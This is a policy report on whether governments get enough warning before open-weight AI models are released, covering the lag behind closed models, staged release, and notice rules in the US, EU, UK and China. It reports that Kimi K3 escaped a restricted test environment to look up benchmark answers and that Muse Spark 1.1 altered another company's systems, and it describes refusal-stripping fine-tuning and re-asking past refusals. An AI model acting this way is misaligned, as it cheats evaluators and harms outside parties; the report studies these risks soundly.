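| gpt-oss, limit for carrying out a reviewer's suggestion | 14 business days |
| Inkling-Small, from preview to publication of the weights | 15 days |
| Fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* | About 17 hours on two chips |

None of these periods covers a complete review. OpenAI announced its delay within days of the planned launch, so the 25 days were for additional tests. Axios reported on 15 July that Thinking Machines would publish Inkling-Small's weights after testing, and Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives the release date as 30 July. However, the company had already tested the larger model in the same family. The 17 hours cover only the training runs, which used models far smaller than gpt-oss.

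Testing safeguards should take less time for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because reviewers assume attackers will remove the safeguards anyway and can skip most of the work. By comparison, testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

Thirty days would probably be enough for a prepared team to remove a model's refusals, train it further in one or two dangerous fields and compare it with the best open models, but it would not be enough for a team that still had to find computing power, collect training data and write its tests. A month has about 21 working days. If the developer took 14 of them to respond to criticism, as OpenAI allowed itself, seven would remain for the first experiments, the outside review and the decision.

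Testing also uses up time that defenders could spend on repairs. In Commey's model, a 30-day window gives defenders an 18% chance of a real head start at the baseline rates. If they had to wait three weeks for the test results, they would have nine days left, and the same formula gives about 6%. The government could let defenders start on the first day, but it would then be giving them the AI model before knowing how dangerous it was.

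A government could save time by preparing before the notice arrives. OpenAI tried its method on o4-mini before the outside review began, and reviewers could practise on a developer's previous open-weight model. They would then need the new weights only for the final training runs and tests, and could spend most of the 30 days on the results.

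## Do closed models and API-first launches already give governments warning?

Governments get some warning of open-weight releases even if nobody notifies them. The most capable models have so far been closed, and open-weight models have matched them only months later. A government that tests the leading closed models therefore learns roughly what the public will soon be able to download. If this is right, notice matters most for closed models, because new dangers appear in them first. Notice of an open-weight release would mostly tell officials what they already know.

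Some developers also host an open-weight model for a week or two before they publish its weights. During that time a government can test the model as any other customer could.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

To measure the lag, researchers find the first closed model that scored as well on a test as a given open-weight model, then count the time between the two releases. The result depends on which tests they use. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Open-weight models* also lists a separate index for cyber skills and a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer attacks on simulated company networks. Its US counterpart,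 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), has compared individual Chinese models with American ones.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier leading scores.

| Source and date | Open-weight models | Skill | Lag |
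|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of leading models | Overall | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of leading models | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
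| Mozilla, September 2026 | Leading models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Leading models | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Overall | 177 days |

Estimates of the lag vary even for a single model. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind in CAISI's tests and five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks. But it did worse on a long simulated attack than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not a leader in hacking even then. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably more accurate, because developers can train their models towards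 public tests.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range runs from below the score of GPT-5, released the previous August, to above that of GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6. The average gap over several models is less uncertain. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch estimates it at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. It adds that closed developers keep their most advanced models unreleased, so the true gap may be larger. A government with access to those unreleased models would get a longer warning than the public figures suggest.

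AISI cautions that its results apply only to hacking. The evidence on biology is older and less reassuring. Zhang notes that in August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, a leading closed model, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. A version of DeepSeek's R1, released just six weeks after o3, did about as well. A government watching closed models would have had very little warning before open-weight models reached this level on the test.

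### What does a trailing model add?

The case against special notice also relies on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. If an attacker can download an equally capable model today, releasing another adds little risk. Thinking Machines used this reasoning when it released Inkling, after its tests found no dangerous capability beyond those of existing open-weight models. But it did not think that finding sufficient, so it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make an existing capability easier to misuse.

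Any such comparison needs a baseline, and Zhang points out that people often have trouble agreeing on one. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other downloadable models. People who argue that open-weight models are safe because they trail closed ones instead compare them with models that attackers can use only through a provider. If the provider's controls have stopped an attacker, that attacker gains a great deal when an open-weight model catches up, even six months later.

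AISI's tests support this objection. The open-weight models' safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

Commey points out that the lag between two release dates does not measure how long any particular attacker has to wait, because attackers differ in what other ways they have to get the capability.

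A trailing model can also add risk by being cheap. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long run against a simulated network costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. V4 Pro did not get as far into the network on average, so the extra attempts do not fully make up for its lower skill, but they help an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

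Epoch AI also found that a model some months behind the leaders could do real damage. In October 2026, it reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users. A leading closed model might have done the same, but its provider would have had a chance to notice.

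A new open-weight model probably adds little to what people can already do if better open-weight models are available, but it may add a lot if only closed models are better, especially for people who could not get around a provider's controls.

### What can a government do with the lag?

The lag is most useful as time to prepare. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders who have the best closed models can act before others get similar capabilities without the same safeguards. Commey's formula, at the baseline rates, gives defenders about a 49% chance of a real head start with a four-month window, compared with 18% with a 30-day one. If defenders can use the closed model throughout, the lag helps them more than the month of access in the US executive order. This is the best argument against special notice, and it holds even if no one knows which open-weight model will catch up, because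 a hospital has to repair the same software whichever model finds the flaw.

But defenders can't count on a four-month lag between closed and open-weight models. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking ability fell from between six and ten months for models released from January to September 2025 to between four and seven months in July 2026. Epoch's estimate of the overall lag rose from three months to four. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates held, the gap would close in about 11 months. That extrapolation is fragile, but it shows that today's lag is a poor basis for predicting next year's.

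Sudden advances are harder still to plan for. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that the lag it has measured between closed and open-weight models does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. A government could know in April that the capability existed, but not whether the public could download it by August or only the following year.

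The lag also doesn't show which release will have the capability. In December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind and Amazon Ergo about six. A model's capabilities can surprise even its developer. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and changed only the later stages of training. On its page for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reports that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks, and that this capability "developed faster than we expected". Officials who watched only closed models had little chance of predicting such a jump from this update.

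The lag between closed models and open-weight models of similar capability can give governments as much time to prepare as advance notice would, but it doesn't let them change a release before it becomes irreversible. For that, officials need to know which model is coming. If they know only that some open-weight model will probably reach a certain level this year, they cannot fine-tune it to see what an attacker could make of it, or ask its developer to hold it back.

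### Staged release since GPT-2

A hosted launch before the weights are published identifies the model. It is a form of staged release, like OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019. Fearing misuse, OpenAI withheld the largest version's weights for 264 days after announcing the model, according to Commey. Later developers often published weights on the day they announced a model, as with Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The public launch of those models therefore gave governments no warning.

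OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size. Thinking Machines proposes staging the access to a single model instead.

| Stage | Who gets access | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Early use of the hosted model | Selected defenders | Weaknesses to repair and signs of how others might misuse the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Specialised tools that detect or block attacks |
| Inspection of the weights | Vetted safety researchers | How the model fails and how dangerous further training could make it |
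| Monitored public access | Everyone | Patterns of real misuse |
| Open weights | Everyone | Independent research and adaptation, but no further control |

Thinking Machines' template for early access is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations Claude Mythos Preview so that they could prepare their defences before the public had it. For hosted fine-tuning, Thinking Machines mentions the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, who had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

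The stages need not end in publication, because a developer would move to the next one only if the evidence supported it, and could hold a model back until defences improved. But Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence would be enough, how to measure whether defenders are ready, or what should make a developer stop. It also wants the stages to move quickly, since defenders learn little from a model that others have surpassed. Its first release, Inkling, was less gradual than the proposal. Outside testers had early access, but the company released the weights to the public on the day it announced the model.

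Monitored public access reveals less if the developer has already announced a release date for the weights, because anyone planning serious misuse can wait two weeks and then work unobserved. A hosted period without incidents is therefore better evidence about accidents and casual misuse than about determined attackers.

### Kimi K3 and the 11-day gap

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI used the gap to jointly test the model's hacking skills. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

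The agencies asked Kimi K3 to develop exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. In an attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed every step in one of ten attempts.

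Kimi K3's hosted period gave both governments real warning. A week after launch, they knew that the model was the best open-weight model yet at hacking but still well behind the closed models. Governments get less warning when a model is released without a hosted period. GLM-5.2's weights came out on 16 June, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, 22 days too late to influence the release.

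But the test of Kimi K3 was narrow. The way Moonshot hosted it limited the agencies to some of their tests, and they based their overall estimate of the model's hacking ability on a single benchmark. AISI had already said it would run its full comparison once the weights were public, too late to affect the decision to publish them. The agencies also tested the model as Moonshot served it, without adversarial fine-tuning.

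Another problem came to light only in August, after the weights were public. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had escaped from a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. According to MacCarthy, the escape did not involve breaking into anyone else's systems.

Moonshot published on schedule. Neither agency had the power to make a Chinese developer wait, and the results gave them no strong reason to ask. The voluntary US review would not have delayed the release either, since it does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

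A developer may also choose to delay releasing a model's weights. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during the delay and then released the weights under a permissive licence. Z.ai decided how long to wait, whom to consult and what result would be good enough.

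### How Moonshot trimmed Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot repeated the pattern with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3. It opened hosted access on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). It met that deadline, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the next day.

This time Moonshot had changed the model before launch because it intended to publish the weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising during training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

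It then measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the attacker chooses.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

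The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of what it would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3. Maier values the comparison, which developers rarely publish, but notes that 81% is still high for a model that anyone can download. An attacker could also try to train the missing skills back in.

Moonshot defends the release by comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with models that are already available. It does not want open weights to extend what AI can do in hacking, and it says the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own figures, the model is also slightly behind DeepSeek's open one, so the marginal risk looks small. Maier objects that outsiders cannot check the comparison with closed models because Moonshot used an internal benchmark.

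Moonshot's three-month rule turns the lag between closed and open-weight models into a release policy, with no upper limit on capability. If closed models become able to attack a power grid, the rule allows the release of an open-weight model with the same ability three months later. Whether that is acceptable depends on what defenders can do in three months, and comparing models doesn't measure that.

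A government could have used the 12 days of hosted access to check Moonshot's figures, but neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro before the weights came out, though they may have tested it privately. Moonshot had set the date itself, and the US review still gave it no reason to wait. A hosted launch lets a government test a model, but only if it has people ready to start within days.

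### A hosted version of a different model

Meta planned a looser kind of API-first release for Muse Spark. It opened Muse Spark 1.1 to the public through an API on 9 July 2026 and kept the weights private. MacCarthy wrote in August that Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. Kimi K3's users tried the same model that Moonshot later published, but experience with Muse Spark 1.1 is only indirect evidence about 1.2, which may have different faults.

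Muse Spark 1.1, the older version, was involved in a serious incident during a cybersecurity test. It reached the internet because Irregular, which ran the test, had misconfigured the test environment, and it then altered another company's internal systems. MacCarthy argues that whether or not Meta publishes the weights for 1.2, it should test the model just as rigorously and make sure it does not do the same.

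Meta disclosed the breach on 5 August, 27 days after the public launch of Muse Spark 1.1. Moonshot and Z.ai each hosted their models for about two weeks or less before publishing the weights. If Meta had released the weights on that timetable, people would have been downloading them for at least 13 days before the disclosure.

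## Do any notice rules treat the two kinds of release differently?

Two current schemes require less of open-weight releases than of API deployments. The US framework for reviewing covered frontier models reportedly leaves out open-weight models. China's filing rules apply to services offered to the public, so a developer that only publishes weights does not have to file. The European Union, California and New York apply the same notice duties to both kinds of release. Two American measures single out publication for extra attention, but one is a 2024 recommendation that the government never adopted, and the other concerns encryption code.

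| Rule | Who tells whom | When | Access to the model | Binding? | Different for open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14409 | Developer tells federal officials | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Yes | No | No |
| US framework of August 2026 | The same | Reportedly the same | Yes | No, on paper | Yes, reportedly exempt |
| EU AI Act | Provider tells the Commission | Within two weeks of knowing the model will pass a threshold | Only if the Commission asks | Yes | No |
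| EU Code of Practice | Signatory reports to the AI Office | By launch, with some leeway | Report only | Only for signatories | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developer tells the public | By launch | No | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer tells the public | By launch, from January 2027 | No | Yes | No |
| UK practice | Developer tells the AI Security Institute | By agreement | By agreement | No | No |
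| China's filing rules | Service provider tells the internet regulator | Before public launch, in practice | To the service | Yes | Yes, publication alone is outside them |
| US recommendation of 2024 | Not settled | Before wide release of weights | For testing | No, never adopted | Yes, aimed at open weights |
| US encryption rule | Publisher tells two agencies | By publication | Link or copy | Yes | Concerns published source code, not AI |

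Only China makes a company wait for officials before launch, and only when the company offers a public service.

### Executive order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 refers simply to AI models, without distinguishing them by how they are released. Its ban on mandatory licensing covers their "publication, release, or distribution", which fits a download as well as a hosted service.

A developer that wants to take part first asks the government whether the model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer may then give officials up to 30 days' access and work with them to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. A May draft of the order set the period at 90 days.

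An open-weight developer could follow the same steps and publish the weights at the end. But the order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, and many open-weight launches have no partner stage. If a developer goes straight to public download, the order does not specify when the government's access should begin.

Other parts of the order could help defenders use what a review finds, and they don't depend on release mode either. The order directs the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

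### The unpublished August framework

Officials had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with a small group of companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the group included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and that those present agreed to the arrangement.

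The administration has kept the framework private, so public knowledge of its contents comes from unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites several people briefed on the meetings, who said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who also said that open-weight models were exempt. The two reports agree, but they may share sources because only a few people had seen the framework.

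The exemption is therefore fairly well supported, but its limits are unclear. Axios' sources said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. They also described a clause under which nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. That clause leaves open what officials may ask of a developer before release, when notice matters.

According to the sources, developers would store the model in a high-security environment, keep detailed logs of who used it and limit their own employees' access during the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Such models would suit worst-case testing like OpenAI's on gpt-oss, but none of these accounts mentions whether reviewers may fine-tune a model.

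The exemption may deprive open-weight developers of a review they would like to have. It does not relieve them of a legal duty, because the scheme is voluntary. Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model, and that some feared customers would prefer closed models that looked government-approved. They might still arrange tests with the Commerce Department, which signs separate agreements with individual developers. In May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

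### Would a capability jump end the exemption?

Two reports describe different ways that exempt open-weight models could become subject to White House review. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press coverage, cites people familiar with the framework who said that an open-weight model exempt at first might have to undergo review after a breakthrough in capability. That sounds like a condition already attached to the exemption. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told industry representatives at the 4 August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. That would be a change of policy, and it would not have to wait for a breakthrough.

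Neither report gives a threshold or identifies who would decide that a model had passed it. Such a trigger would also be hard to apply before the weights are public, because officials must hear about the breakthrough from the developer, and an exempt developer has not been asked to tell them. If officials discover it by testing the published weights, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, they can review the model but can no longer affect its release.

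The administration has not announced an end to the exemption, so it probably still stands in December 2026. But the evidence for it dates mainly from August, and officials could have changed the text since then without outsiders finding out. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and on 13 October Conner still listed which models it covers as an unknown.

Keeping the framework secret is a choice, because the order classifies the hacking benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, Mitchell reports. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right has also called for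 publication, and adds that the White House left most open-source developers out of the preview.

Ending the exemption would affect American developers of open-weight models, such as Nvidia and Thinking Machines, but would do little about Chinese ones. The framework relies on voluntary cooperation, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

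### GPT-5.6's limited preview

The clearest example of the American process in use is the release of a hosted model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, in the weeks before the framework was finished. OpenAI had planned to make the model available to everyone on 26 June 2026. It showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and they asked it to start with a smaller release. OpenAI agreed to begin with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were.

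The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* collects the public statements. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as possible. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The preview therefore lasted about 12 days. The government may have had the model for longer, but OpenAI did not disclose whether or when officials received access before the preview. No one has published what officials tested or what result satisfied them.

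OpenAI was formally free to refuse. But two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so OpenAI had reason to expect trouble if it went ahead. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The compromise also depended on OpenAI hosting the model, which let the company admit a few customers first and the rest later. If the model had been open-weight, partners who received the files early might have leaked them, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA. To get the same protection, officials would have had to ask OpenAI to delay publishing the weights or to host the model first.

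### The EU's notification duty

The European Union's AI Act contains the earliest compulsory notice in the table. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so they often know before training starts. The Commission's 2025 guidelines therefore ask providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. If a company knows in January that the model it will launch in August will pass the threshold, it should notify the Commission in January.

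This gives officials far more time than the American scheme but much less information. The notification has to show that the model meets the condition, mainly through an estimate of computing power. In January the model does not yet exist, so nobody can test it. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it does not have to submit the model for testing or wait for permission to launch it.

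The Commission can separately demand access to a model under Article 92, through an API or other technical means, including source code. It may use this access to evaluate the model if the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. If an open-weight model is already on the market, the Commission can download the files.

The legislators explain in recital 112, part of the Act's preamble, that early information is especially important for models planned for open-source release, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release. Yet they gave those models the same two-week deadline as every other model, and they did not require notification a set number of days before publication.

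### How far the open-source exemption goes

The Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover notification. It frees their providers from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't need a representative inside it. Open-source providers still have to respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

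These exemptions end when a model has systemic risk. Developers of large open-weight models then have the same duties as developers of large closed ones, including notification, safety testing and reporting serious incidents. Below the threshold, developers don't have to notify anyone about either kind of model, so the exemptions make no difference to notice at any size.

The exemption also covers fewer models than the everyday meaning of "open" suggests. The licence must let people use, change and share the model freely, and the developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. According to the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with very many users to agree to separate terms. Meta's Llama licence would not qualify because it sets such a limit at 700 million monthly users.

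The computing threshold has a larger effect on which open-weight models the Commission hears about. A common estimate of training effort is

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

DeepSeek's V3, a leading open-weight model when it came out in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users, but it may have to learn about the model without a notice from the developer. The threshold applies to closed models too, but it is more likely to miss developers who train efficiently, and several of the best-known of these publish their weights.

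Altered versions mostly don't require notification either. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the Commission would be notified about the original model but not about the many uncensored copies that follow.

A developer can also try to stay out of the EU market by clearly excluding it in its terms. If another company then builds the model into a product there, the guidelines treat that company as the provider. The duty to notify would then fall on a business that did not train the model, after the weights were already public.

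### From an API to open weights under EU rules

Publishing the weights of a model that is already on the EU market does not appear to trigger a new notification. The duty to notify arises when a model meets the condition for systemic risk, and publishing its weights doesn't change whether it meets that condition. "Placing on the market" means making a model available for the first time, and the Commission's guidelines count both API access and an upload to a public repository. A company that launched a model through an API in March and published its weights in October would have placed it on the market in March.

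The Commission therefore gets no automatic notice of an open-weight release, the one step that a provider cannot reverse. A provider might mention plans for such a release in its original notification, but Article 52 does not specifically require it to.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly fills this gap. The Code is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show how they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused in July 2025. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance another way.

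Before placing a model with systemic risk on the market, a signatory must write a "model report" that describes the model, the risks the company assessed, its test results and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must send the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time of launch. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter interim report at launch and the full one up to 15 business days later. For an open-weight model, officials could therefore receive the complete results three weeks after the weights are released.

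The Office should see a company's general safety framework before launch. This framework explains how the company assesses risks and decides whether to release a model. The Code requires the company to settle it at least two weeks before launch and to give the Office access within five business days. But because the framework covers the company's methods in general, it may reveal little about the particular model.

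After launch, a signatory has to update its model report if it has reason to think that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. The listed examples include serious incidents and material changes in the model's capabilities or use, but they do not expressly include publication of the weights. In many cases, though, publication would undermine the justification. If the original report relied on account bans and filters to limit misuse, those protections would not apply to downloaded copies. The Code also lists a developer's release and distribution strategy among the possible sources of systemic risk, so it is difficult to argue that publishing the weights is irrelevant.

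It is less clear when the Office would learn of it. The Code requires a company that deliberately changes a model to finish its update before the changed model reaches the market. Publishing identical weights changes how the model is released but not the model itself, so a company could dispute that this deadline applies. Even if the company finished the new assessment first, it would have five business days to send the update to the Office, so officials might receive it after the weights were public.

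### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold and about 30 times the estimate for DeepSeek V3. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

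The definition of "deploy" covers both kinds of release. To deploy a model is to make it available to someone else for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". An API customer uses the model, while a person who downloads the weights can also modify and copy it. Giving access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count as deployment, so a developer can have outsiders test the model before publishing anything.

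The report contains basic information such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators took part. A company can publish the report at the moment of launch, so the state gets no advance notice of the release, and it gets no access to the model either. As in the EU, moving an unchanged model from an API to open weights seems to require no new report, since the model is neither new nor substantially modified.

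State officials may still learn about a model before its release through another requirement. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. A company that uses a powerful model internally before launch might have to discuss it in that summary. But the summary covers risks from internal use, and the company need not disclose when or how it plans to release the model.

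New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will require developers to publish information about their models by the time of launch, whether they host the models or release the weights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that prohibition in amendments that brought the law close to California's.

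The two states differ more on incident reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and California normally gives them 15 days from discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Both rules cover open-weight and API releases, but they will probably produce less information about open-weight models, because a developer without usage logs may never learn of an incident.

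### British practice

No UK law requires developers to notify the government before releasing a model. The UK's AI Security Institute relies on agreements with companies, so it depends on what each company is willing to share and when. In late 2024, for example, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested two hosted models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before their release.

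Companies have also made commitments of their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had announced. The signatories included Meta, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), all of which publish weights. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models and, as appropriate, to give trusted actors, including their home governments, detailed information that they could not make public. The commitments apply equally to open and closed models, but they set no deadline for sharing information before a release.

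For an open-weight model from a company with no agreement, the institute has to use whatever access the public has, as it did with the hosted version of Kimi K3.

American rules could also affect Britain's early access to American models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the trusted partners given early access under the August framework could include foreign governments, and the UK did not answer questions about it. Conner adds that the framework might prevent companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, and open-weight models really are exempt, an American developer could find it easier to show Britain an open-weight model before release than a closed one.

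### China's filing rules

China's rules depend on whether a company offers a service. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. This requirement covers almost any general chatbot.

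The written rule on algorithms lets a provider file within ten working days after starting its service, but in practice the regulator expects a generative AI provider to complete the process before launching to the public. This process is closer to a licence than anything in the Western rules. The company submits its assessment, information about its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, and gives officials a way to try the service.

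The Measures expressly exclude companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer that posts weights online but provides no service would therefore not have to file, while a company that builds a public chatbot from those weights would. The rule makes sense if the government's main concern is what Chinese users read, since the company that runs the chatbot can control its answers.

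The tests reflect that concern. A February 2024 technical standard required providers to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including political content, discrimination, breaches of commercial confidentiality and violations of personal rights. At least 90% of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable. A model could pass without anyone measuring how well it hacks or what it knows about making viruses, so the filing would give officials little warning of the dangers that matter most for open weights.

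Most leading Chinese developers of open-weight models also run chatbots, so they already have to deal with the regulator. The 2024 standard gave the others a commercial reason to file, because under it companies building a service on someone else's model were supposed to use one that had already been through the filing process. But a developer can file for a chatbot without giving notice that it is about to publish the weights. As the law stands, Moonshot did not have to tell the regulator the date on which people abroad could download Kimi K3, either when it launched the hosted model or when it later uploaded the weights.

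### The 2024 recommendation on open weights

The US government once came close to a policy specifically on publishing model weights. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used emergency industrial powers to make companies report on their training of the most powerful models, their safety test results, who held the weights and how the weights were protected. It also asked the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to study models with widely available weights.

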